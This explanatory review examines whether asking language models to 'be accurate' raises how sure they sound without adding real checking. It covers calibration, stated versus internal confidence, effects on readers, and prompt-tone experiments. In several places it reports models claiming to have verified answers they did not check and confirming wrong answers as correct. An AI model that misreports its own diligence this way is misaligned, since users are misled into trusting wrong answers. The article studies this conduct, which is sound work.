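# When requests for accuracy make language models sound surer without checking more

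## What a request for accuracy can and cannot change

A large language model is a program that writes text in small pieces, predicting each piece from all the text before it. People who use one for important work often add a request for accuracy, which is any wording that asks for care, rigour, checking or correctness, such as "be accurate", "double-check this" or "take this seriously". The request may lead the model to work more carefully, or it may change only how the model describes its work. A user can rarely tell which from the reply alone.

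Suppose a user asks how many days lie between 14 March and 2 June, and the model replies that there are 79. The right number is 80. The user asks again in a new conversation, adding "please be accurate", and the model replies: "There are 79 days. I have carefully verified this." The answer is still wrong, but the reply now includes an assurance phrase, wording that vouches for the answer or for the work behind it. Someone who saw only the second reply would probably trust the wrong answer more than someone who saw only the first.

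A request for accuracy can change expressed certainty, procedure and correctness, and it can change each without the others. Expressed certainty is how sure an answer sounds, in words or as a stated number. Here it went up, but correctness stayed the same. Procedure is what the model did to reach the answer, including reasoning steps, recalculation, searches and the use of other software. The two replies don't show whether the procedure changed. The model may have counted the days month by month before the second reply and made the same mistake again, or it may have counted nothing, and a claim to have checked would read the same in either case.

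Models differ in how they respond to such a request. In *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled*, Romanov and Niederer (2025) gave three models a long extract from a biology paper followed by questions, an order that led the models to misread one question. In a follow-up message, they told each model to reread the task, find and quote the source for every item, look for omissions and write a corrected answer. Over ten runs per condition, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from no correct answers to 90%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 30% to 100%, though both added the right laboratory protocol without removing the wrong one. OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.4 rose only from 10% to 30%, and in 70% of runs it confirmed its wrong answer as correct. The test was narrow, with few runs and only one misread question.

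A change in procedure also doesn't guarantee a better answer. One task in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026) was to confirm that somebody holds a stated belief, which does not depend on whether the belief is true. When models were told to fact-check, they checked the belief itself instead of whether the person held it, and their accuracy on false claims fell. In the basic version of the task, forbidding fact-checking raised that accuracy for every model.

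### Five kinds of request

Requests for accuracy differ most in how much they settle about the work.

| Kind of request | Example | What it settles about the work |
|---|---|---|
| Bare quality word | "Be accurate." | Nothing |
| Stakes | "My job depends on this." | Nothing, though it gives a reason for care |
| General order to check | "Double-check your answer." | That a check should happen, but not which one |
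| Named procedure | "Recompute the total by a second method and compare." | The steps, and a comparison that can come out badly |
| Effort setting | "High", chosen in a menu or sent by a program | Roughly how much reasoning to do, but not what to check |

Simply asking a model to be accurate can backfire. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, had ten models, all now superseded, summarise scientific texts. When the prompt included the words "do not introduce any inaccuracies", the odds that a summary of an abstract contained a broad, unqualified conclusion were 1.9 times those with a plain prompt (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead produced fewer such summaries, 24 in 100 with the accuracy prompt against 31 with the plain one. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the request for accuracy,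 because the same prompt also asked for a "comprehensive and information-dense" summary, which alone might push a model towards sweeping statements. Romanov and Niederer also criticise the wording, because a model that cannot reliably judge whether its own text is factual cannot act on an instruction to avoid errors. They recommend specific guidance on what to include or how to verify it.

Whether a phrase acts as a general instruction or an effort setting can change between versions of a product. In April 2025, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code treated "think", "think hard", "think harder" and "ultrathink" as switches for increasingly large reasoning budgets, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *Claude Code* (2025). Today, according to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, only "ultrathink" is still a keyword, which adds an instruction and can raise the effort level for that turn. "Think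 hard" is passed to the model as ordinary text. A phrase that a user learned earlier may therefore work quite differently now.

### Where extra work has to come from

A language model writes its reply in tokens, which are short words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026) describes the process. Software turns the input into a list of numbers, a long chain of matrix multiplications turns that list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the model picks one token and appends it. The computation then repeats for the next token, so a reply of 200 tokens takes 200 passes. The weights, the billions of numbers in those matrices, stay fixed once training ends, and no wording in a prompt changes them.

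Each pass goes through the same layers in the same order, whether the next token is the answer to a hard sum or the word "the". A longer input makes a pass take somewhat more computation, so the work per token is only roughly fixed. In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) tested whether Qwen-2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters make fuller use of their layers on harder problems. They estimated the layer after which the network mostly refines a prediction it has already formed, and found it at about the same depth for everyday sentence completion, school arithmetic and competition mathematics. Versions of the models trained in long reasoning showed no greater depth either, which suggests that their better results come from writing more. The models are small, and the researchers concede that some of their measures are unstable. Tokens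 are also not equally useful, even though they take about the same computation. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) found that accuracy tended to rise with the share of tokens whose prediction settles only in the late layers, and that this share tracked accuracy more closely than length did.

Some limits on what a model can solve in a single pass have been proved. A standard transformer, the design behind most current language models, cannot in general tell whether two points in a network are connected if it has to answer at once. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, show that writing intermediate tokens first extends what a transformer can solve, and that the size of the gain depends on how many it writes. If the number of steps can grow as a polynomial in the length of the input, a suitable transformer can solve exactly the problems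 that are solvable in polynomial time. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, make the same point about tasks in which each step depends on the one before, such as iterated squaring. For example, starting with 3 and repeatedly squaring and keeping the remainder after division by 11 gives 3, 9, 4, 5, 3. In their experiments, written-out steps greatly improved accuracy on such tasks, most of all in models with few layers.

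Extra work therefore has to take the form of more tokens before the answer, different tokens (such as a fresh calculation instead of a restatement), several independent attempts that a person or program then compares, or tool calls. A tool call is structured output that specifies a tool, such as a search engine or calculator, and its inputs. The surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result to the model.

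The word "carefully" adds a token or two to a prompt and changes the probabilities of what follows. If the question is how many days separate two dates, the model may become more likely to write out the calculation ("17 days left in March, 30 in April, 31 in May, 2 in June"), or it may become more likely to write "I have carefully verified this" without checking anything. The word might even change the answer from 79 to 80 with no added output tokens, since a different input can give a different prediction, but the model would have done the same amount of work.

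An assurance phrase that comes after the answer cannot have improved it, because the model had already written the answer. An effect is harder to rule out when the phrase comes before the answer. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) examines the conditions under which transformers can learn to use meaningless filler tokens for hidden computation, so text that looks empty doesn't prove that the model did no work. But that finding is about what training can produce, and it gives no particular reason to think that a model does any arithmetic while writing "let me be careful here".

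### Hidden reasoning and the effort setting

Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained to write out long reasoning before they reply, typically by showing them worked examples and then rewarding correct answers to problems with checkable solutions. Hidden reasoning is the part the user does not see, and it can be most of the text. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, a response can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. The company bills for these tokens and reports how many there were, but does not return their text. A developer can therefore compare the counts with and without "be accurate" to see whether the request led to more reasoning, but cannot tell from them what the reasoning contained.

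The effort setting directly changes how much work a model does before it responds. OpenAI's levels run from "none" to "max", depending on the model, and Anthropic's from "low" to "max". Anthropic's setting affects more than thinking time, so at a higher level Claude also reads more files, runs more tests and double-checks more. In the company's tests on two recent models, Claude also tried more edge cases and verified more of its work at a higher level.

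The model receives the setting's level alongside the prompt, as what Anthropic calls "one more input the model responds to", and training has taught it how to behave at each level. A higher level leads to more work because of that training, not because it adds weights. Nothing in the design of a transformer prevents training from linking the word "carefully" to more work in the same way, but whether it has done so must be established for each model.

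### Performed and real diligence

Real diligence is extra work that could have changed a wrong answer, while performed diligence is using the language of careful work without doing it.

The definition includes "could have" because a check can be sound without changing the answer. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) sorts the re-checks in a model's reasoning by their outcome. A step counts as a successful repair only if it exposes a real error and replaces it with something correct. "Let me recompute... I still get 70" falls into the other class, together with steps that reaffirm a wrong result. This is a sensible way to find wasted effort, but it is too strict as a test of care, because a sound recount of a correct total would have caught a mistake if there had been one.

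A check can also catch one kind of error and miss another. *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026) compared AI agents, which are models that plan and act over many steps, with and without mandatory checks on their work. All eight agents with the checks recalculated their headline numbers from saved inputs, while only one of the eight without them did. The checks changed the procedure, but they did not cover the part of the work where the decisive error arose, and repeating a calculation from the same inputs will not reveal a fault in those inputs.

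*Redundant Checks Before Action* (2026) examines whether an inspection supplies a fact that the choice needs. In its key-and-door task, the agent already has a register that determines which action can succeed. An agent that inspects a key anyway uses a tool and leaves a record of the inspection, but learns nothing that could improve its choice.

### The hypothesis and its rival

The hypothesis that requests for accuracy make a model sound surer without checking more can be tested. An experimenter could ask the same model the same questions many times, with and without a request for accuracy that names no procedure. The hypothesis predicts that the request raises expressed certainty, adds little or no real checking, and leaves the share of correct answers about the same. It fails if certainty does not rise or if the model does more checking of a kind that could catch its errors. No published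 experiment seems to have measured all of this at once for such a request, so the evidence is piecemeal.

There is reason to think that a model's stated confidence can change independently of its internal confidence, which researchers measure from the model's own probabilities or from how much its repeated answers vary. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*. Cues such as criticism or approval, placed before the question, raised stated confidence without bringing it closer to internal confidence. Those cues were not requests for accuracy, so the result shows only that stated confidence can rise in this way. If requests for accuracy have the same effect, they damage calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, in any model that already sounded too sure. Training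 could produce such an effect through the reward model, which developers train on human preferences and then use to score another model's answers during training. If people prefer answers that sound assured, the reward model gives those answers higher scores.

The rival hypothesis is that the request does trigger more checking, at least in models trained to reason. The best support comes from Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, which states that whether Claude thinks on a given turn "is promptable" and that adding "Please think hard before responding." encourages it to do so. The same page gives no figures for how much the phrase adds. It warns that the effect can depend on exact wording, that no effort level guarantees any thinking on a given request, and that developers should compare samples with and without the phrase before relying on it. More thinking also does not necessarily mean more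 checking. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), a prompt to think more brought no overall gain in accuracy at any of three training stages. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that reflection during reasoning mostly confirms the answer a model already has.

A null result could mean that the model already checks its work without being asked. Anthropic advises users of its Fable models in Claude Code to leave out reminders to test or check because, it says, these models verify their own work with less prompting. A request for accuracy might not change how such a model checks its work, and an assurance in its reply could be true.

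## Measuring how certain the answer sounds

Researchers measure expressed certainty in three ways. They ask the model to rate its confidence as a number, they count assurance phrases and hedges (wording that signals doubt, such as "I think" or "I am not sure"), or they ask readers how likely the answer is to be right. These methods can give different results for the same reply. "There are 79 days" contains no assurance phrases or hedges, but most readers would think it sounds confident.

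### Numbers, phrases and readers

Researchers can ask a model how likely its answer is to be right, on a scale such as 0 to 100% or 0 to 10. Some scales use words instead. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), models chose among ten phrases, each with a range of probabilities, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). Such scores are easy to average and to compare with the share of right answers. Researchers can also collect them when a company keeps a model's internal probabilities private.

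But users rarely ask for a number, so the score describes the model's response to a question that most real conversations don't contain. The score also depends on the question's wording. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, took 99 trivia questions that DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 had already answered, kept the answers fixed, and asked for the confidence again in equivalent words. The scores moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold. In *Look It Up* (2025), two wordings of the question produced closely correlated scores in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet (r = 0.84 to 0.88). Both results can be true, because a correlation stays high when every score rises by the same amount. Researchers testing a request for accuracy should therefore ask for the confidence in exactly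 the same words with and without the request, because rewording the question could shift the score as much as the request does.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models state more confidence in an answer when it appears as their own reply than when it appears in the user's message. An experimenter who pastes the answer into a fresh prompt may therefore get a lower confidence figure than a user who asks in the same conversation.

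Counting phrases requires no extra question to the model, so it works on ordinary replies, including old saved ones. The researcher lists assurance phrases and hedges, then compares how often each kind appears per hundred words with and without the request for accuracy. The method is easy but crude. With a careless list, the "sure" in "I am not completely sure" counts as an assurance. Even with a careful list, the count doesn't show whether the rest of the text contradicts a hedge. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) told GPT-3.5 to sound unsure about a physics answer on two carts that collide and stick together. The explanation began with doubt about the answer but ended by affirming it, stating that the carts "would indeed have the same velocity".

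Readers' ratings reflect the whole text. Steyvers and colleagues showed people a question with the model's explanation and asked them for the probability that the model's answer was right. This comes closest to measuring what matters in use, which is how much someone believes the answer. But ratings also depend on the reader's own knowledge, their general trust in AI, and the length of the reply, so a higher rating alone doesn't show that the wording became more certain. Collecting ratings also costs far more than a count.

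### Calibration error

The standard summary of how well stated confidence matches accuracy is the expected calibration error. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

expected calibration error = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

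Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, states 90% confidence every time and gets 70 right. All the answers fall into one bin, so the error is |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20. If a request for accuracy raises the stated confidence to 96% and 70 answers are still right, the error rises to 0.26, which is the pattern the hypothesis predicts.

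But the same error can arise in other ways. If the model still states 90% but gets only 64 right, the error is also 0.26, although the answers sound no surer than before. If the stated figure rises to 96% and the number of right answers rises to 76, the error stays at 0.20, although the answers sound surer. The formula also ignores the direction of each gap, so an underconfident model that states 50% and gets 70 right has an error of 0.20 too. A study of requests for accuracy therefore has to report average confidence and accuracy separately, not only the error.

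A low error also doesn't mean that you can use the confidence scores to find the wrong answers. A model that states 70% confidence for every answer and gets 70 of 100 right has an error of zero, but its right and wrong answers all have the same score. To measure how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, researchers use the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

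Current models vary widely on this measure. On Meyer and colleagues' trivia questions, stated confidence had an AUC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5. These scores are very good, but the models made only nine and eight errors, respectively. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on judging an author's age. In five of them, stated confidence either did not predict correctness or tended to be higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so a high number mostly reflected which model had produced it. The two tasks are very different, and a model may have a better basis for judging its memory of a fact than its guess about an author.

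Errors in the answer key can also make a model look overconfident, because a right answer given with 95% confidence may be marked wrong. Meyer and colleagues checked by hand every answer that the key had marked wrong and found that four of DeepSeek's and three of Sonnet's were right.

### Stated and internal confidence

Zhang and colleagues made the broadest comparison of stated and internal confidence. They tested 30 openly available models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on ten tasks and asked each model to score its confidence from 0 to 10. Eight of the tasks had a fixed set of options, such as deciding whether a sentence is grammatical. For these, internal confidence was the probability the model assigned to its chosen option relative to the others. For the other two tasks, which had free-form answers, they sampled five answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and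 treated wide variation as low confidence.

On individual questions from the eight tasks with fixed options, the two measures were barely related. Their average correlation was 0.135, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. One reason is that many models gave nearly the same high score to everything, so the score could not reflect differences between questions. The scores were still useful in a small side experiment with GPT-4.1 nano, in which the researchers sampled 16 answers per question and took a vote. Weighting each vote by its stated confidence raised accuracy from 73.1% to 78.3%.

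Sixteen of the models were base models, which have learned only to continue text. The other 14 were instruction-tuned, or trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations, like the models in chat products. The average calibration error of stated confidence was 0.191 for base models and 0.287 for instruction-tuned ones. This fits the idea that instruction tuning also makes models sound too sure.

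Two details weaken that reading. First, the prompts for base models included two worked examples with middling confidence scores (5 and 6, or 4 and 5), while those for instruction-tuned models included a single score of 2 as a format example. Zhang and colleagues found that example scores influence the scores a model gives. Second, the internal confidence of the instruction-tuned models was badly calibrated, with an error of 0.286 against about 0.13 to 0.14 for base models, so their probabilities were about as far from the truth as their words. Internal confidence is a useful second measure, but it doesn't directly measure a model's knowledge, and a model whose words match its probabilities can still be far too confident.

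The test of criticism and approval mentioned earlier comes from the same study and covered three models on the eight tasks with fixed options. The critical texts included a complaint that the last answer was full of mistakes, and the approving ones called the model a genius. The test also used irrelevant texts, such as a remark about discussing philosophy with a toaster. A separate instruction told the model to make its stated confidence reflect its internal probabilities.

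| Added text | Mean stated confidence (0 to 10) | Correlation with internal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Approval | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant text | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Instruction to report internal probabilities | 8.40 | 0.22 |

The changes after criticism, approval and irrelevant text were all statistically significant. The instruction to report internal probabilities changed neither measure significantly. This is unsurprising, since nothing suggests that telling a model to read off its own probabilities enables it to do so.

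The result shows that a sentence irrelevant to the answer can make a model state higher confidence. It gives only weak support to the hypothesis, even setting aside that none of the added texts was a request for accuracy. The shifts are small, equivalent to about 2 to 4 percentage points. In the worked example, a rise of 4 points would take the calibration error from 0.20 to 0.24. The models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and their names match the base versions in the study's list, so they are apparently not the kind people chat with.

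An irrelevant remark about a toaster raised confidence slightly more than criticism did, and approval exceeded irrelevant text by only 0.16 points out of 10. Much of the effect may therefore come from adding any text at all. An experiment on "be accurate" would need a third condition, with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, to show that a rise in confidence came from the request itself.

### How close the evidence comes to a request for accuracy

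No published study appears to vary a phrase such as "be accurate" or "double-check" and measure the model's stated confidence. The closest is probably *Evaluating Prompt Engineering Techniques for Accuracy and Confidence Elicitation in Medical LLMs* (Naderi, Atf and colleagues, 2025), which tested five models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, on questions from Persian medical board exams. It varied the prompt style, the confidence scale and the randomness of the output across 156 configurations. Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy but also led to overconfidence, and emotional prompts inflated confidence further. An emotional prompt can resemble a statement of stakes such as "my job depends on this", so this result is the best available hint that raising the stakes makes a model sound surer. However, a plain request for care may work differently from an appeal to emotion.

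People also commonly tell the model that it is an expert. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, gave GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama-3-70B science questions from high-school to graduate level and asked them to answer in different roles. The models stated higher confidence as an "expert" and lower confidence as a "layman", while their accuracy stayed about the same. These are chat models, much larger than the three in the test of added texts, so small base models are not the only ones that can sound more or less sure without a matching change in accuracy. Assigning a role still differs from asking for accuracy, because a model that plays an expert may copy the way experts talk, while "be accurate" gives it no character to imitate.

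*DoubtBench* (Ahuja, Dwivedi and Kurmi, 2026) varies a plain instruction to check the answer, across 6,400 tasks and six models. It scores only whether the answer is right and includes no question about how confident the models are. Adding a fixed confidence question after each answer would supply most of the missing measurement.

The higher a model's confidence starts, the less room a request has to raise it. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) audited small open models under several versions of each prompt. For their main comparison, they asked five instruction-tuned models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to state their confidence in response to a follow-up question, and measured internal confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question, the models answered only 16% to 29% of the questions correctly.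 Their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points higher than their internal confidence. For Llama-3.2-3B, the calibration error was 0.085 for internal confidence and 0.625 for stated confidence, so its internal confidence was much closer to its accuracy than its stated confidence was.

On four easier tests, the difference between the two calibration errors was typically near zero or negative, so this large gap is not a general property of the models. The problem arises mainly when a model states high confidence on questions that are too hard for it. A test of requests for accuracy should therefore include questions the model often gets wrong, since high confidence is mostly justified on easy ones.

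The figures for MMLU-Pro also imply that average stated confidence was already between about 85% and 98%. A model that states 98% has almost no room to go higher, so if "be accurate" failed to raise its number, that would be weak evidence against the hypothesis. The request could still add assurance phrases and make readers more trusting, which is a good reason to count phrases and collect readers' ratings even when a stated number is available.

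Some replies also contain no usable number. Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence score in only 0.2% of cases on a sentiment test under one paraphrase of the prompt, though it usually gave one under other versions. If a request for accuracy changed how often a model gives a number, the averages with and without the request would cover different sets of answers and would not be comparable. Karmakar and Chatterjee therefore recommend reporting the share of readable scores for every combination of model, test and prompt.

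### What certainty does to readers

Sounding surer matters because it changes what people believe. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But*, a preregistered experiment with 404 people. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on the other four. The first group saw plain answers. In the second, half of the answers opened with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and in the third, half opened with an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

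First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised the share of correct final answers from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects in the same direction (77.6% agreement and 67.9% correct), but these were not statistically significant. Counting hedging phrases would give both kinds the same score. People who saw no AI answers did best, with 74.2% correct, so first-person hedges roughly undid the harm from an AI that was wrong half the time.

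The benefit of hedging depended on that high error rate. Kim and colleagues assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge carried no information about whether the answer was right. It made people more cautious in general. Among participants who saw first-person hedges, a hedge raised the share of questions they got right from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong, but lowered it slightly, from 92.2% to 89.2%, when the AI was right. With a system that is nearly always right, the same hedges could do more harm than good. The results suggest that readers would accept more wrong answers if a request stripped the hedges from a reply, but the experiment didn't test the effect of adding assurances such as "I have carefully verified this".

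Steyvers and colleagues had 179 people rate explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o that varied in length and in expressed certainty, from "I am not sure" to "I am somewhat sure" to "I am sure". Each step up in expressed certainty made readers more confident that the answer was right, with very strong evidence for all three models. The explanations included "I am sure" because the researchers had told the models to include it, not because the models had checked their answers.

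Readers also trusted long explanations (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5) more than short ones (34 words), and short ones more than a bare statement of certainty. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement of certainty, both barely better than chance. So a request for accuracy that only makes the reply longer could make readers more confident in a wrong answer, even if the reply contains no assurance phrase and the stated number stays the same.

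In the part of the study that used unedited explanations, the models' internal confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for readers, so the models contained useful information that readers lacked. When the researchers kept only the ratings in which the expressed certainty matched the model's internal confidence, readers' judgements of which answers to trust were more accurate. Readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, probably because most readers didn't know enough to replace an answer they doubted.

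Later studies mostly agree that explanations raise readers' confidence more than their accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. When they could read its explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. In one, sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong answers, which suggests that readers do better with something they can check than with a more persuasive text.

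However, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared several explanation conditions on two datasets and found no evidence that the condition substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy; the dataset mattered more. The style of an explanation may therefore influence people less than a direct statement such as "I am sure", at least when they must make their own decision and have other information to go on.

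People can also become overconfident without any assurance from the model. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote Python code. In some tasks the code contained a defect that passed the available checks, and in others the defect caused a check to fail. Participants often missed the defects that passed the checks, while feeling highly confident. Many of them ran checks of their own, but these were too general to expose the fault. When a check visibly failed, they readily found the problem.

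## Measuring whether more answers are right

Few researchers have tested whether a plain "be accurate" leads to more correct answers. Most related studies have instead varied the user's tone, the stakes or the emotion in the prompt. Their results are still useful because these prompts, like "be accurate", don't specify what the model should do differently, so any gain has to come from how the model reacts to the wording.

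### Politeness, flattery and threats

Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in *Mind Your Tone*, asked four inexpensive models 570 exam questions in seven tones. They took ten questions from each of 57 subjects in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. The neutral version had no added text, while the others opened with a line that was polite, rude, flattering or threatening, such as "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the tones, averaged over ten runs.

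| Model | Neutral | Polite | Very rude | Flattering | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 89.8 | 90.7 |
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 81.0 | 81.2 | 80.8 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4 | 81.1 | 78.0 | 78.1 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9 | 73.0 | 67.0 | 60.5 | 64.2 |

The same tone helped one model and hurt another. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest with threatening prompts, while both OpenAI models scored lowest with them. Even within the Gemini 2.5 family, flattery lowered Flash Lite's score by about 10 points but made almost no difference to Flash's. A user who finds a phrase that works on one model therefore has little reason to expect it to work on another. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) had already found that politeness was similarly hard to predict, sometimes raising performance and sometimes lowering it.

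None of the seven tones is a request for accuracy. The closest line is "Try to focus and try to answer this question", one of the milder rude openings. Rude openings as a group changed the scores by between −2.6 and +1.6 points, but the others were insults, so this is weak evidence about the effect of asking a model to focus. The threats also included abuse, so they are a poor substitute for "my job depends on this".

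Dobariya and Kumar suggest that a threat may lead Gemini 2.5 Flash to do more hidden reasoning, and that GPT-5-nano may treat the threat as a safety problem. They call this speculative. They found that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's response times varied by up to 40% between tones, but response time alone doesn't show what the model was doing.

### Run noise and question sampling

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1.3 points higher under threat, or seven or eight more correct answers out of 570. Dobariya and Kumar treated each of the ten runs as one observation and found the gain statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 1.9 points. But all ten runs used the same questions, so the interval describes what would happen if someone ran those 570 questions again. It doesn't show how much the threat would help with new questions, which is what a user wants to know.

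Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources of error. A model can answer the same question differently each time, which is run noise (Wang calls it prediction noise). The researcher could also have drawn an equally good set of questions that happened to be easier or harder for the model, which is question sampling (data noise). The two add up:

total variance = variance from question sampling + variance from run noise

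Averaging over ten runs reduces only the noise between runs. If a model gives identical answers on every run, even a one-question difference between two tones looks perfectly repeatable, though a different set of questions could reverse it. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite showed almost no variation between runs, so Dobariya and Kumar compared its answers question by question. For the other three models, they compared run averages.

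The standard error from question sampling gives a sense of how far a score might be from the model's score on all questions of that kind:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / N)

The standard error of an accuracy score is √(p(1 − p) / N), where p is the share of correct answers and N is the number of questions. If a model answers 81% of 570 questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.81 × 0.19 / 570) = 0.016, or about 1.6 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 84%.

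A comparison of two tones can be more precise than this, because both tones use the same questions and a hard set lowers both scores. The precision depends on how many answers change. Suppose a threat produces a net gain of 8 correct answers out of 570, or 1.4 points. If 8 wrong answers became right and none became wrong, the standard error of the gain is about 0.5 points, and the gain is probably real. If 30 became right and 22 became wrong, the run averages are the same, but the standard error is about 1.3 points and the gain could easily be luck.

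The largest effects are not in doubt. GPT-5-nano's accuracy fell 11 points under threat, which is more than four times the standard error even without accounting for the questions being the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's loss under flattery easily passed the question-by-question test. The small shifts in GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash are much less certain.

A small set of questions can mislead, and the results of a companion test with 50 questions did not carry over to the set of 570. On the small set, GPT-4o scored 2.2 points higher with very rude prompts than with neutral ones, a difference that appeared significant when runs were compared (p = 0.011). On the large set, it scored 0.1 points lower with very rude prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 92% with very rude prompts and 84% with neutral ones on the small set, a gap of four questions, but 67% and 71% on the large one. The two sets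 also differed in content, so rudeness might help with one kind of question and hurt with the other.

Repeated runs are still worth doing. Wang finds that when two models answer the same questions, run noise usually adds more to the uncertainty about their difference than question sampling does. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical comparison that uses one run and doesn't match answers by question can detect only differences of at least about 11 points. Matching the answers and averaging over runs lowers this to 2 to 4 points. It is still a mistake to leave question sampling out of the final margin of error.

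Any change of wording can also move a score, even one unrelated to tone. In *PROOF*, Chetvergov, Solovev and colleagues (2026) tested models on 18,486 multiple-choice questions about facts and found that neutral rewording changed accuracy by as much as 26.5 points, more than twice the largest effect of tone in the table. As with stated confidence, a gain from "be accurate" means little until the experimenter compares it with the effect of neutral rewordings.

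### Stakes and emotion

The idea that emotional appeals improve answers owes much to *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers added eleven phrases to the prompts for 45 tasks and tested six models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. One phrase was "This is very important to my career", and others told the model to be sure or to take another look, so the set overlaps with ordinary requests for accuracy. The main results were relative improvements of 8% on one collection of tasks and 115% on a harder one, BIG-Bench.

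The average gains in the same study were much smaller. Without worked examples in the prompt, the mean score on the first collection was 51.65 with the original prompts and 51.98 averaged over the eleven phrases. It reached 55.24 only when the researchers picked the best phrases. Even if none of the phrases had any effect, some would beat the original prompt by chance, so picking the best ones would appear to show an improvement. With worked examples, the average gain was larger, from 47.97 to 50.02.

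Relative gains are also misleading on BIG-Bench, where a score of 0 means random guessing and 100 means expert performance. Llama 2 rose from 0.06 to 1.56 on average, which is 26 times its original score but still barely better than guessing.

In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) recalculated the average relative gain across all of the original benchmarks as 2.58%. They then tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, on 750 reasoning questions they had checked by hand for errors. They added one of the emotional phrases at random to each question, so that no single phrase could dominate the result. Accuracy rose by a statistically insignificant 1% (p = 0.74). This is the best direct evidence that stakes phrases did little for models of that period.

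In two studies from April 2026, emotion in prompts had small measured effects on accuracy, though the studies seem to disagree. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) placed a short sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before questions from six benchmarks. Most changes in accuracy were close to zero, and no emotion helped consistently. Results varied most on questions about social situations, where a user's feelings could more plausibly affect the reasoning.

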